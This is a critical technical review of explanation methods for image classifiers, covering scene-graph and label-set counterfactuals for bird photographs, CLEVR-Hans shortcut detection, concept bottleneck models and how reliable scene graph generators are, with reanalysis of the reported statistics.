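Networks of this type usually apply a nonlinear function to each node's vector before averaging, which would let them distinguish the two birds. The formula omits this step, but its sum includes repeated colours. A bird with eight black parts adds "black" eight times, whereas a plain label set lists it once. The higher precision could come from counts, from binding or from training on the reference distances. Training the same kind of model on sets of compound labels would help separate these causes, because such sets contain the same facts as the graphs.

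The edit counts show a smaller advantage. The graph method needs 1.23 fewer edits than the set-based method, but 0.68 more edge edits. In these graphs, adding a part or an attribute adds one node and one edge, while recolouring a part changes only a node. So the set-based method's images seem to differ from the source more in attribute values, and less in which parts and attributes the annotators recorded, than the graph method's do. The set-based method needs fewer edits than the region method but has a slightly higher mean edit distance.

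Dimitriou and colleagues illustrate the results with three photographs of a Rusty Blackbird, for which each method retrieves a photograph of a Brewer Blackbird. In one case the set-based method's choice includes additional birds, and in another it shows only part of the bird. They attribute the graph method's better choices to its separate node for each instance of a concept. This explanation is doubtful for the extra birds, because they probably have no nodes in the graphs. If so, the edit distance could not have penalised them, and the graph method may have avoided them by chance.

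The explanation is more plausible for the partly visible bird. If a leg with one recorded colour is out of view, the graph lacks two nodes and two edges. A plain label set may lack only "leg", because the colour still occurs elsewhere on the bird. A missing part therefore makes a larger difference in the graph method, which should make it more likely to avoid such pictures. In another example, the source bird's leg and tail are missing from its graph, and the graph method finds a picture that lacks them too. The explanation then leaves out edits that only reflect how the photograph was framed. But missing parts cannot be a general weakness of the set-based method, since its images need the fewest edge edits on average.

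The two groups also disagree about what an explanation should change. In one example, the region method's explanation in effect gives a Gray Catbird a striped wing so that the classifier labels it a Mockingbird. Dimitriou and colleagues object that the altered bird would not be a realistic Mockingbird, because it would have pairs of attributes that no annotated Mockingbird has, such as an eye-ring together with a grey breast. Their own method always leads to a photograph of a real bird and lists every recorded difference between the two birds.

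Realism matters less for finding out what a classifier depends on than for advising someone, such as a rejected loan applicant. If changing only a bird's stripes changes the decision, the decision depends on the stripes, even if no real bird looks like the altered one. A complete list of the differences between two real birds also includes those the classifier ignored.

### Which picture people prefer

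In their 2023 study, Dervakos and colleagues showed 33 people two counterfactual pictures, one from the set-based method and one from a region method, and asked them to choose the bird that looked more like the one in the source image, ignoring posture and background. In the text, they attribute the competing method to Goyal and colleagues, but in the results table they name Vandenhende and colleagues, whose source images they also used.

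| Classifier | Set-based method | Region method | Can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 34.93% | 14.65% | 50.42% |
| VGG-16 | 23.65% | 13.68% | 62.67% |

More than half of the answers were "can't tell", because the two methods often retrieved similar or identical images. Dervakos and colleagues conclude cautiously that their method did about as well as one with access to the classifier's layers.

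In 2024, Dimitriou and colleagues repeated the comparison using their graph method and 33 student volunteers. Against the set-based method, the students chose the graph method's picture in 48.86% of comparisons, chose the other picture in 19.32%, and were undecided in 31.82%. Against the region method, they chose the graph method's picture in 48.42%, chose the other picture in 26.27%, and were undecided in 25.31%.

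The percentages for graphs and sets match 88 judgements, with 43 for graphs, 17 for sets and 28 undecided. A chi-square test of whether all three answers were equally common gives the reported p-value of 0.003. Many undecided answers could also produce a low p-value, so this is not quite a test of whether students preferred graphs to sets. Comparing 43 with 17 directly gives a p-value of about 0.001, so the preference would be unlikely to arise by chance if the judgements were independent. They probably were not, because each student could judge as many pictures as they liked, and a few students may have supplied a large share of the 88.

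Sets and graphs can also be compared roughly through the region method, since both were tested against it. Excluding undecided answers, the set-based method beat the region method 70% of the time with ResNet-50 in 2023, and the graph method beat it 65% of the time in 2024. The studies differ too much for a precise comparison, but they do not suggest that graphs beat regions by more than sets did. The evidence that people prefer graphs to sets therefore comes only from the 88 direct judgements.

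These judgements were also about pictures, and the students did not compare a graph with a list of labels or one list of edits with another. Their answers support the graph method as a way of finding a suitable photograph, but do not show that people understand a graph better than a set of labels.

### Teaching people to recognise a species

A different kind of study tests whether explanations help people learn. Participants see examples of two unfamiliar species together with explanations, then identify new photographs without help.

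Goyal and colleagues ran such a study with 26 graduate students in machine learning. Whenever a student chose the wrong species, one version of the program only reported the mistake. Another highlighted the region most important for the predicted class, using a method called GradCAM, and a third highlighted the regions to swap. Highlighting the regions to swap led to the highest accuracy, but the improvement was statistically significant only at a confidence level of 87% over no explanation and 51% over GradCAM. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) notes that these levels are lower than usual.

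In *SCOUT*, Wang and Vasconcelos (2020) added two useful controls to a test of their own region method. Some learners saw randomly chosen regions, and others saw whole photographs with no region highlighted. Vandenhende and colleagues then compared three region methods on 155 pairs of species, with 25 crowd workers as learners. They blurred everything outside the highlighted regions so that learners had to rely on the explanation.

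Dimitriou and colleagues adapted this design to graphs. Seventeen students learned from photographs, their scene graphs and the edits between them. Another 16 learned from only the graphs and edits.

| Study | What learners saw | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Goyal and colleagues | no explanation | 71.09% |
| | GradCAM regions | 74.29% |
| | regions to swap | 78.77% |
| Wang and Vasconcelos | random regions | 60% |
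| | whole photographs | 77% |
| | *SCOUT* regions | 95% |
| Vandenhende and colleagues, random image pairs | *SCOUT* regions | 77.4% |
| | regions from the 2019 method | 76.7% |
| | regions from their own method | 80.5% |
| Dimitriou and colleagues | photographs, graphs and edits | 93.88% |
| | graphs and edits only | 89.28% |

Dimitriou and colleagues compare their results with a figure of 82.1% for the region method and conclude that people learn better from concepts than from pixels. The 82.1% comes from an earlier study by Vandenhende and colleagues, with different learners, and applies to image pairs chosen to show the method's advantage in matching body parts. For randomly chosen pairs, the earlier study's result was 80.5%.

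The regions from *SCOUT* led to 95% accuracy in its own study, which used a single pair of species, but only 77.4% in the later one. This 17.6-point difference between two studies of the same method is larger than the 11.8-point advantage of graphs (93.88% against 82.1%). The choice of species, the learners and how much of the photograph they could see may account for that whole advantage.

The result for the 17 students is particularly hard to interpret because they saw whole photographs, while the learners in the region study saw mostly blurred ones. No group in the 2024 study saw labelled photographs without graphs. In the *SCOUT* study, whole photographs alone led to 77% accuracy, so the photographs probably account for some of the 93.88%.

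The 16 students without photographs provide better evidence. They had to match words such as "cone" to what they later saw in the test images, and they scored 89.28%, when guessing would have given about 50%. This shows that the descriptions contain enough information for people to tell the species apart. A table of compound labels with the changes marked would contain the same information about a single bird, so the score is not evidence that graphs are better than sets. The study had no group that learned from such a table.

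The teaching result also does not establish what the classifier used. Dimitriou and colleagues conclude that participants came to understand the classifier's reasoning, but a good field guide could also teach students to recognise the species without any information about the classifier. People who learn the real differences between species will usually agree with an accurate classifier, even if it relies on the background and they rely on the beak.

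To justify teaching only bird species, Dimitriou and colleagues imagine a collection of photographs in which the bedrooms contain televisions and the kitchens do not. A classifier might learn to rely on the television, and the edits would then often include "add TV". People would ignore this advice and recognise the rooms by common sense, so an explanation could be faithful to the classifier and still be useless for teaching. In a more relevant test, learners would predict the classifier's answers on photographs that it gets wrong, such as a kitchen with a television.

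## Coloured shapes: a classifier that relied on the colour of one object

The imagined classifier that recognised bedrooms by their televisions had learned a coincidence in its training photographs. Nobody knows every coincidence in a real collection, but researchers who draw their own scenes can plant one and check whether an explanation reveals it. Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting (2020) did this in *Right for the Right Concept* with the CLEVR-Hans dataset. It is named after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to unconscious signals from the people around him.

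### A planted colour

The images come from the program behind CLEVR, a collection of computer-drawn scenes with simple objects. Each object is a cube, a sphere or a cylinder, large or small, rubber or metal, and has one of eight colours. The smaller version of the dataset, CLEVR-Hans3, has three classes:

| Class | Rule | Planted in the training and validation images |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a large cube and a large cylinder | the large cube is always grey |
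| 2 | a small sphere and a small metal cube | the small sphere is always metal |
| 3 | a large blue sphere and a small yellow sphere | nothing |

Each class has 3,000 training, 750 validation and 750 test images. The test images follow the same rules, but the colour of the large cube and the material of the small sphere vary at random. A classifier that has learned the rules should do equally well on the validation and test images, while one that relies on grey should do worse on the test images.

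Suppose a classifier puts a scene in class 1 only if the large cube is grey. Two test images each show two cubes and a large blue cylinder, all made of rubber. In the first, the large cube is grey and the small cube is red. In the second, these colours are swapped. Both scenes belong to class 1, but the classifier puts only the first there. The images have the same label set, {cube, cylinder, large, small, grey, red, blue, rubber}, and the same counts, so an image-level list loses decisive information in the sense defined at the start.

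Such a list could show at most that grey matters, which wrongly suggests that a small grey cube would be enough. A list of objects makes it easy to state the fault, which is that the classifier requires the large cube to be grey. Compound labels such as "large grey cube" would also work, because CLEVR has only 96 combinations of shape, size, material and colour.

### From an image to a list of objects

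Stammer and colleagues built a classifier with two parts. The first uses Slot Attention, a method that divides an image's features among a fixed number of vectors, called slots, so that ideally each slot describes one object. The classifier has ten slots and turns each into a row of attributes, with a 0 or 1 for every shape, size, material and colour, plus three coordinates for the object's position. The researchers had already trained this part on the original CLEVR images, using labelled objects.

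The second part is a Set Transformer, a network that computes the class from the rows and gives the same answer regardless of their order. The rows are its only input, so an attribute can affect the class only through its entry in a row.

To find out which entries mattered, Stammer and colleagues used integrated gradients. This method raises all entries together from 0 to their actual values and adds up how strongly the output responds to each one along the way. For entry j of the list z, the importance is

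IG_j(z) = z_j × ∫₀¹ ∂g(αz)/∂z_j dα,

where g is the classifier's score for the class and α runs from 0 to 1. Take a made-up score of large × cube × grey for a single object with all three attributes. When every entry has reached α, the slope with respect to grey is α², which averages 1/3 over the whole path. The entries for large and cube also get 1/3 each. The explanation therefore marks grey as being just as important as the size and shape that the rule requires, which reveals the fault.

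The formula multiplies by z_j, so an entry of 0 always has an importance of 0. The method can therefore mark only attributes that are present, and would miss it when a class depends on something being absent.

### Heat maps and corrected explanations

For comparison, Stammer and colleagues trained an ordinary image network and explained its decisions with GradCAM heat maps. A heat map over the large cube does not show which of the cube's attributes mattered. They illustrate this problem with images of handwritten digits, in which each digit has its own colour during training. A small network classified 100% of the training images correctly but only 23% of the test images, where the colours no longer matched the digits. Its heat map for a misclassified zero correctly covered the digit but did not show that the colour had caused the error.

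They then tried to correct both classifiers through their explanations. During training, they added the penalty

λ/N × Σᵢ Σ_d (A_id − e_id)²,

where N is the number of images, e_id is the importance that the explanation gives to entry d of image i, A_id is the importance it should have, and λ sets the strength of the correction. For the image network, A marked the pixels of the relevant objects. For the object-list classifier, it marked the attributes in the class rule. No real users took part, since a program supplied perfect feedback from the known rules.

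| Accuracy | CLEVR-Hans3, with planted correlation | CLEVR-Hans3, without | CLEVR-Hans7, with planted correlations | CLEVR-Hans7, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image network | 99.6% | 70.3% | 96.1% | 84.5% |
| Image network, corrected heat maps | 99.7% | 70.8% | 96.1% | 89.3% |
| Object list | 98.6% | 81.7% | 96.9% | 91.0% |
| Object list, corrected attributes | 100.0% | 91.3% | 98.8% | 95.0% |

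On CLEVR-Hans3, correcting the heat maps barely helped, because they already highlighted the right object, the cube. Correcting the attributes raised test accuracy by almost ten points. The corrected classifier came close to 100% when given the true object lists instead of the predicted ones, so most of its remaining errors came from predicting those lists from the image. Correcting the heat maps did help on CLEVR-Hans7, the larger version with seven classes.

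Using an object list did not stop the classifier from relying on the planted colour. Before correction, it got only 53% of the class 1 test images right. If all eight colours are equally common in the test images, a classifier that always required grey would get about 12% right, so this one relied on grey only partly. It did better than the image network, but that lead is hard to attribute to the list itself, because only the object-list classifier had learned from labelled objects whose colours were unrelated to their shapes.

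A correction that took less work applied one rule, "never use grey", to all images. It raised accuracy on class 1 from 53.0% to 83.5%, but overall accuracy only from 81.7% to 83.3%. Overall accuracy weights the three classes equally, so average accuracy on the other two must have fallen from about 96% to 83%. Stammer and colleagues call the overall gain minor and do not discuss this loss. The results also varied widely between training runs.

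More recent systems have the same difficulty with CLEVR-Hans3. *Transparent Visual Reasoning via Object-Centric Agent Collaboration* (2025) reports 78.5% with the planted correlation and 52.6% without it. *Object-Centric Case-Based Reasoning via Argumentation* (2025) reports 75.1% without it, which is also below the uncorrected object list of 2020. According to *Abductive Logical Rule Induction* (2025), the rule-learning program NEUMANN avoids relying on the planted correlation, but it needs carefully designed background knowledge and a vision model pre-trained on CLEVR.

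Labelling every object takes a lot of work, so Tiwari, Schwalbe and Finzel (2026), in *Weakly supervised concept Bottleneck Learning*, use labels for only 1% to 15% of the training images, or 90 to 1,350 images for CLEVR-Hans3. They report that a separate rule-based program can then classify the scenes about as accurately as systems whose parts learn together. Cluttered scenes may be harder, since *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) points out that slot methods separate regions well but often attach complex attributes such as texture to the wrong object. A list that records which attributes belong to which object can therefore still contain errors.

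### Counts, binding and relations

The grey cube calls for binding and nothing else that a scene graph adds. Some classes in CLEVR-Hans7 need more:

| Rule | What the description must keep |
|---|---|
| a large cube and a large cylinder | binding of size to shape |
| at least five small objects, including a green, a brown and a purple one | binding and counts |
| a small cyan object in front of two red objects | binding, counts and a relation |

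An object list keeps the first two as long as it does not merge identical rows. It has no entry for "in front of", but the Set Transformer can compute this relation from the coordinates. The explanation can then mark the coordinates of the objects involved, but not the comparison between them. Coordinates are much less useful for a relation such as "wearing", because a helmet in front of a man's face and one on his head can have almost the same position.

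A classifier may also fail to use information that its input contains. Correcting the attributes reduced the error in the explanations by 54% on average for CLEVR-Hans7, but by only 29% for the cyan-and-red class and for another class with three spheres. Stammer and colleagues suspect that the Set Transformer is bad at counting.

### Concept bottleneck models

The object-list classifier is a kind of concept bottleneck model, which first computes a score for each named concept and then computes the class from those scores alone. If h turns an image x into concept scores and g turns the scores into a class, the model is f(x) = g(h(x)). *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) tests this design on grading osteoarthritis and on the CUB bird photographs, where the concepts are mostly compound labels such as wing colour.

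Users can change a concept score and observe whether the class changes, which the retrieval methods in the previous sections do not allow. The result is good evidence about g but not about h. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) traced concepts back to the pixels and found that they did not correspond to anything meaningful in the image. A class may therefore depend on the score for "black wing" while that score depends on something other than the wing.

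In many of these models, g is linear, meaning that it multiplies each concept score by a weight and adds up the results. This makes each concept's contribution easy to read. But as Turan, Asadulla and colleagues (2025) note in *Neural Concept Verifier*, linear models fail on counting and on rules of the form "one or the other but not both". Suppose a class contains photographs with a cat or a dog but not both, and the score is w₁ × cat + w₂ × dog + b. A positive score means that the photograph is in the class, which gives four conditions:

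- cat only: w₁ + b > 0;
- dog only: w₂ + b > 0;
- neither: b < 0;
- both: w₁ + w₂ + b < 0.

Adding the first two inequalities gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, and adding the last two gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b < 0, so no choice of weights works. The label set contains enough information to apply the rule, so the failure comes entirely from the linear step. Turan and colleagues replace this step with a nonlinear network that receives only a few selected concepts. During training, a second program selects misleading concepts so the network learns to resist them. They report that this also helps against planted correlations.

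### Describing each object separately

*Object-Centric Concept-Bottlenecks* (2025) extends the design to photographs with several objects. A detector proposes boxes around objects, and the program discards poor or overlapping ones. A vision-language model then scores the same vocabulary of concepts for the whole image and for each box. The program combines these scores and passes them to a linear classifier.

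One way to combine the scores is to concatenate them, which puts the scores for each box side by side and keeps the binding. Taking the maximum instead keeps only each concept's highest score in any box, and summing adds up each concept's scores across the boxes. If size, colour and shape are separate concepts, summing gives the same result for the two scenes with grey and red cubes.

To test the method, its developers built COCOLogic, which sorts photographs from COCO into ten classes by logical rules. "Empty Seat", for example, means a couch or a chair and no person. The results were:

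| Input to the linear classifier | Accuracy on COCOLogic |
|---|---|
| Whole image | 58.8% |
| Whole image, with more concepts | 60.0% |
| Image and boxes from a general-purpose detector | 62.4% |
| Image and up to three boxes from a COCO detector, summed | 68.8% |
| The same, maximum | 68.7% |
| The same, concatenated | 66.3% |
| The same, counted | 62.0% |

The paper says the rules include counting constraints, but these count kinds of object rather than individual objects. "Pair of Pets" requires exactly two of the three kinds cat, dog and bird, so an image with four dogs and a cat qualifies, but one with only two dogs does not. A correct label set would therefore be enough to decide all ten classes. Taking the maximum, which discards counts and binding, works almost as well as summing and better than concatenation.

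The boxes probably help simply because a close-up makes it easier to recognise a small object, such as a fork or a wine glass, that the description of the whole image misses. The COCO detector also had the advantage of being trained to find the kinds of object that appear in the rules. With the general-purpose detector, the gain over the larger image-level list was only 2.4 points.

Describing each box separately leaves out interactions between the objects. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports a small test on 500 COCO photographs in which the vision-language model GPT-4o distinguished activities and scene context better than an object detector did. However, GPT-4o also wrote the phrases for the test, which may have favoured it.

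### Games and towers

Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues (2023), in *Relational Concept Bottleneck Models*, let concepts describe pairs of objects as well as single ones. A designer specifies which facts may contribute to a prediction, and the model tries every possible choice of objects. In simplified form, its score for whether player v wins a game of rock-paper-scissors is

wins(v) = max_u f(v, u),

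where f computes a score from the hand signs of v and another player u. Taking the maximum means that one suitable opponent is enough. One of the learned rules is that v wins if v shows paper and some u shows rock. Like the label "eats Fish" in sets of sets, such a rule expresses "at least one" but does not count.

The second task uses 1,000 images of disks in a Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where no disk may lie on a smaller one. The model has to identify which disks are in a correct position. Every tower made from the same three disks has the same label set, so only the order of the disks distinguishes one tower from another. The concepts are the relations "larger than" and "directly on top of".

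The results are areas under the ROC curve, a measure on which guessing scores about 50 and perfect ranking scores 100:

| Model | Rock-paper-scissors | Tower of Hanoi |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary concept bottleneck, linear | 54.7 | 51.0 |
| Ordinary concept bottleneck, nonlinear | 53.0 | 54.9 |
| All facts in one fixed list, linear | 50.7 | 82.9 |
| Relational, linear | 51.0 | 100.0 |
| Relational, nonlinear | 100.0 | 100.0 |
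| Relational, with learned logical rules | 98.8 | 100.0 |

The ordinary models could not solve the task, because they process one hand or one disk at a time and the result of a game depends on both hands. The facts in rock-paper-scissors are also only attributes bound to players, and the relational model also fails if it is linear. A nonlinear classifier given a complete list of players and their signs could presumably solve the task too.

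The tower is better evidence for relations. With linear classifiers, arranging the facts by the disks they connect improved the score from 82.9 to 100. After training on towers of three disks, the relational models also still scored around 85 on towers of seven, whereas the fixed list has no place for an extra disk.

Barbiero and colleagues also checked whether the predictions depended on the concepts. They added enough noise to the images to make about half the concepts wrong, which reduced all the models to chance level. After they restored the correct concepts, the nonlinear relational model's score rose from 51 to 82 on rock-paper-scissors and from 50 to 100 on the tower. The ordinary nonlinear model reached only 60 on the tower.

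A decision that depends on concepts can still come with a bad explanation. One learned rule for the tower sensibly places a disk between a smaller one above and a larger one below. Another, as printed, requires each of two disks to be larger than the other, which is impossible. Barbiero and colleagues nevertheless describe the learned rules as matching the known correct ones.

### Answering from triples alone

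The relational models depend on a designer who specifies the possible facts in advance. Yamaguchi and Nishida (2026) avoid this in *Relational Bottleneck Models* by using existing vision-language models without further training. The model receives an image and a question and writes up to five triples, each with an importance between 0 and 1. The same model then answers the question without the image. For each possible next word y of the answer, it combines the probabilities that it gets from the separate triples:

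p(y | R, q) ∝ ∏ₖ p(y | rₖ, q)^sₖ.

Here q is the question, R is the list of triples, rₖ is one triple and sₖ is its importance, rescaled so that the weights add up to 1. For comparison, Yamaguchi and Nishida had the models list up to ten concepts and answer from those.

| Accuracy on GQA questions | Qwen3-VL-8B | Gemma3-12B | InternVL3.5-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the image directly | 60.7% | 44.2% | 61.4% |
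| From concepts | 46.7% | 12.6% | 45.8% |
| From triples | 55.0% | 17.4% | 48.0% |

Triples did better than concepts with all three models on GQA, but not on all the other tests. On MMMU-Pro, a set of difficult questions from academic subjects, InternVL scored 16.9% with concepts and 15.9% with triples. Accuracy on GQA was 6 to 27 points lower without the image.

As with SPICE, the triples do not give each object its own number, so they are the same for both basket scenes. Each factor in the formula also depends on only one triple, whereas a question such as "Is the man with the basket wearing a helmet?" requires three. In a small test, consistent with this concern, the method answered 53 of 100 GQA questions correctly, and giving the model all the triples at once raised this to 59. Using concepts instead of triples, combined in the same way, gave 49.

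Yamaguchi and Nishida also replaced the triples with random ones written for other questions. With Qwen, accuracy fell from 55.0% to 12.4% for triples and from 46.7% to 24.1% when concepts were replaced in the same way. They take the larger drop as a sign that answers depend more strictly on triples than on concepts. But neither method has access to the image at that stage, so both depend entirely on the text and the question. The drop may be larger because random triples are more misleading than random concepts.

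The test also doesn't show why the model wrote its original triples. It had the image and the question when it wrote them, so it could have arrived at "pancake" first and then produced (pancake, is located near, fork) to fit. The final answer would then depend on the triple, but the model might not have used the relation in it to recognise the pancake.

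## Pedestrians and drivers: graphs produced by a model

The retrieval experiments so far used graphs from human annotations. Most photographs have no such annotations, so anyone who wants to explain a classifier on their own images has to use another model to produce the graphs. An odd edit in an explanation may then result from a fault in the classifier or only from a mistake in a graph.

### Riders and people beside parked bikes

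In 2023, Dervakos and colleagues built a test case from freely licensed web photographs of people with bicycles and motorbikes, which they sorted by hand into two classes. The "driver" class has 190 photographs of people riding, and the "pedestrian" class has 69 of people near parked bikes or motorbikes. Both classes contain people and vehicles, so a description can reliably separate them only if it includes the relation between person and vehicle.

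They produced the descriptions with RelTR, a scene graph generator that takes an image and returns triples, with a box around each subject and object. They then converted the graphs to sets of sets. In 2024, Dimitriou and colleagues reused the photographs and the generator but kept the graphs whole. They also tried using a model called BLIP to caption each photograph and a parser to turn the caption into a graph.

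The researchers sorted the examples into classes themselves, so the experiment had no neural network to explain. It can show whether the method finds plausible differences between riders and pedestrians, but not whether the method would reveal what a trained classifier relies on.

### Adding up the edits

For each pedestrian photograph, the program finds the nearest driver photograph and lists the edits between them. It then combines the lists using the importance score from the bedroom example, which is insertions minus removals per explanation. With this score, one photograph that gains three helmets counts as much as three photographs that gain one each.

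The main results of the two studies were nearly the same:

| Change from pedestrian to driver | Sets of sets, 2023 | Graphs from RelTR, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| The person is on the vehicle | add "ride wheeled vehicle" | add (man, on, bike) |
| The person has a helmet on | add "wear helmet" | add (helmet, on, head) |
| The seat is out of sight | remove "have seat" | delete (seat, on, bike) |

In 2023, "ride wheeled vehicle" was by far the most common addition, partly because it combines the counts for "ride bicycle" and "ride motorbike". The caption-based method produced edits that Dimitriou and colleagues describe as similar in meaning to those from RelTR.

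For the class as a whole, whole graphs revealed little that sets of sets had missed. Adding up separate triples removes most of the graph's advantage, because (helmet, on, head) does not record whether the head belongs to the person on the bike. Dimitriou and colleagues say that graphs give more accurate edits for individual photographs because graphs keep the number of objects, but they report no measurement of this accuracy for these photographs.

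They judge the edits by common sense, noting that people wear helmets when riding and cover the seat with their bodies. But the researchers sorted the photographs by whether someone was riding, so a rider without a helmet is presumably still a "driver". The helmet and the seat usually change with the class but don't determine it. Even here, where the rule is known, two of the three main edits are plausible but don't explain the classification.

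Dimitriou and colleagues also totaled the edits to relations and concepts separately. "Riding" was a frequent insertion on both routes, which fits the rule. The concept edits were mostly noise, such as added wheels, even though bikes have wheels in both classes. They attribute the generic triples in their results to errors in the automatic annotation but don't report how many of the triples were wrong.

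Combining explanations can also reveal a real fault. Dervakos and colleagues did this for a classifier that diagnoses COVID-19 from recordings of coughs. In the edits from "negative" to "positive", "female" had an importance of 0.25 and "male" had an importance of −0.25. The researchers checked the training data and found that 42% of the women were positive, compared with 27% of the men. The training data is better evidence than common sense because it comes from outside the explanations. Totals also need checking. In the same table, "symptom" has an importance of −1.30, which by definition means that the edits remove symptoms, but the text calls it the top insertion.

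Averaging reduces the effect of random mistakes in the graphs, but not the effect of mistakes that a generator makes repeatedly. A single bad graph can also matter if its photograph is the nearest "driver" for many pedestrians.

### A helmet the rider already has

Suppose a photograph shows a man riding a bike and wearing a helmet, and a classifier labels it "unsafe" because the scene is dark. A second photograph shows the same scene in daylight, and the classifier labels it "safe". If the graphs of both photographs are correct, the distance between the graphs is 0 and the list of edits is empty. The user can see that the decision depended on something outside the graphs.

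Now suppose that the generator finds the man, the bike and the helmet in the dark photograph but misses the "wearing" edge:

- dark photograph: (man, riding, bike), with an unconnected helmet;
- daylight photograph: (man, riding, bike), (man, wearing, helmet).

The distance is now 1, and the explanation is to add (man, wearing, helmet). But the rider already has a helmet on, and because the edit looks sensible, it hides the classifier's reliance on brightness. Dimitriou and colleagues' opening figure shows the same edit for a man who really is riding without his helmet on, so a reader can't distinguish the two cases from the edit alone.

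An invented edge can have the opposite effect. If the helmet is hanging on the bike but the generator outputs (man, wearing, helmet), the explanation omits the necessary edit.

### Scoring a scene graph generator

Researchers usually score a generator by comparing its triples with human annotations. In *SGG-R³*, Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026) count a triple as correct if all three labels match and both boxes fit. A box fits if the area it shares with the annotated box is at least half of the area the two cover together. Recall at K is the share of an image's annotated triples that appear among the generator's K highest-scoring triples, averaged over images. Mean recall at K computes recall for each type of relation and then averages over the types, so "riding" counts as much as "on".

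The two measures can differ a lot. Suppose an image has ten annotated triples, seven with "on", two with "wearing" and one with "riding":

| Generator | "on" found | "wearing" found | "riding" found | Recall | Mean recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "on" | 7 of 7 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 70% | 33% |
| Uses all three relations | 4 of 7 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 70% | 86% |

Real annotations are even more uneven. The standard benchmark, VG150, is a version of *Visual Genome* with 150 kinds of object and 50 relations. *Reasoning-Aware Relational Representation Learning for Open-Vocabulary Scene Graph Generation* (2026) finds that, among 15 of these relations, "on", "of" and "in" account for 92.4% of occurrences and the rarest six for 0.7%.

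This imbalance favours vague answers. If annotators wrote "on" for 60% of the men on bikes and "riding" for the other 40%, a network that cannot predict which word they chose will be right most often by always answering "on". That answer is usually true, but it also fits a man sitting on a parked bike, so it blurs the difference between drivers and pedestrians. Also, if one rider's graph has "on" and another's has "riding", the edit path between the graphs includes a substitution that doesn't reflect any difference between the scenes.

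Training can give rare relations more weight, but *Modular Diffusion Models for Structured Visual Recognition* (2026) notes that this tends to raise mean recall and lower recall.

In *RelateAnything*, Neau (2026) shows that a method can score well without using the image. He compared his trained model with a table that ignores the pixels and looks up the most frequent relation for two kinds of object. On PSG, a benchmark with 56 relations, the table chose the annotated relation for 50.9% of the linked pairs, compared with 43.3% for the model. Averaged over types of relation, the model was ahead, with 31.6% against 20.7%. The table had the advantage of the correct object names, which the model did not receive.

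A graph filled in from such a table contains little more information than a list of objects. If "wearing" is the most frequent relation between a man and a helmet, the table gives "wearing" whether the helmet is on his head or in his hand. The table is wrong about unusual scenes, where an explanation most needs a graph.

### Results in 2025 and 2026

Feng and colleagues compare several scene graph generators with their own, a small vision-language model. They trained it to list the kinds of object in an image, locate each object and then write the relations between the objects. All values are for K = 100.

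| Generator | VG150 recall | VG150 mean recall | PSG recall | PSG mean recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RelTR | 30.7% | 12.6% | – | – |
| OvSGTR, built to accept new relation names | 41.3% | 8.8% | 41.4% | 28.3% |
| Prompted vision-language model, 72 billion parameters | 3.2% | 3.4% | 14.0% | 13.7% |
| R1-SGG, a vision-language model trained to write graphs | 27.6% | 10.9% | 43.5% | 33.2% |
| SGG-R³ | 36.0% | 14.8% | 52.5% | 44.3% |

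RelTR, the generator in the pedestrian experiments, finds less than a third of the annotated triples even with 100 attempts per image. OvSGTR has the highest recall on VG150 in this table, but its mean recall is the lowest among the specially trained systems. SGG-R³'s recall on VG150 is 37.0% for the most common group of relations, 15.6% for the middle group and 8.1% for the rarest.

The prompted model comes from *Open World Scene Graph Generation using Vision Language Models* (2025), which prompts a general-purpose model for the relation between each pair of objects. The model's low scores probably understate how often it is right because, as Neau points out, exact word matching counts "wearing" as a mistake when the annotation is "wears".

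Recall also does not directly penalize invented objects and relations. *SceneGraphVLM* (2026) warns that a model can raise its recall by producing many unsupported triples, and also measures precision. But precision is hard to measure when annotations are incomplete. When Neau ran a version of his model on PSG, 78% of the relations it predicted were between objects that the annotators had not linked at all. Some of these relations may be invented, and others may be true but missing from the annotations. *ReLIC-SGG* (2026) therefore adds a separate score for finding missing relations that people have verified.

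Checks that do not rely on existing annotations give some idea of the error rate. Neau had a vision-language model propose relations for a training collection and tested them against the positions of the boxes. The test rejected 11.3% of the proposals, including containment relations between boxes that did not overlap. The true error rate is probably higher, because many relations cannot be tested this way. For example, "person wearing tent" passed because the two boxes overlapped.

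In *From Pixels to Concepts*, Oberacker, Deitersen and colleagues (2026) had a person check facts that two models generated about indoor scenes for robots. Only 57.0% of the colours and 60.2% of the materials were correct. These are attributes rather than relations between objects, but an explanation that relies on a car being red needs the colour to be correct. The overall accuracy of 61.4% is generous because the researchers counted every object's class as correct.

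Prompting can also lose information that the model found. In *Code-MIE*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) ask a large vision-language model for as many triples as possible, repeat this three times, combine the answers and remove duplicates. Combining the answers should recover more facts, but it also keeps invented triples that occur only once. Removing duplicates turns three triples of the form (man, wearing, helmet) into one, so the number of riders is lost again.

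When a graph is parsed from a caption, the parser's errors may be a smaller problem than the caption's omissions, since even a perfect parser cannot recover a helmet that the caption does not mention. *Contextualized Evaluation of Vision Language Models through Dynamic, Multi-turn Interactions* (2026) tested a different parser on 50 texts written by models. The parser extracted 231 triples, of which 210 were correct, and missed 29.

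### Finding the source of an error

A user can first compare each edit with the two photographs. An inserted fact should be true only of the second photograph, and a deleted fact only of the first. The helmet edit fails this check because the rider in the first photograph is already wearing a helmet. There were only 69 pedestrian photographs, so the researchers could have checked every edit counted in their totals. The check cannot find a fact that is missing from both graphs, because such a fact produces no edit.

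The next step is to correct the graphs and repeat the search. The classifier uses only the pixels, so its answers stay the same and any change in the explanation comes from the graphs. In the example with the dark photograph, restoring the "wearing" edge empties the list of edits, so the user knows to look for a cause outside the graph. If an odd edit is true of both photographs and remains after the correction, it may reflect a fault in the classifier or a coincidence in the collection.

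To test for such coincidences, Dervakos and colleagues explained the same place classifier using two datasets, COCO and *Visual Genome*. The edits that led from "bedroom" to "veterinarian's office" were very similar in both, so they concluded that the bias came from the classifier. Because the datasets have different photographs and annotators, the same coincidence is less likely to appear in both. The agreement between RelTR and the caption route is weaker evidence, because both described the same photographs and could have missed the same small helmet.

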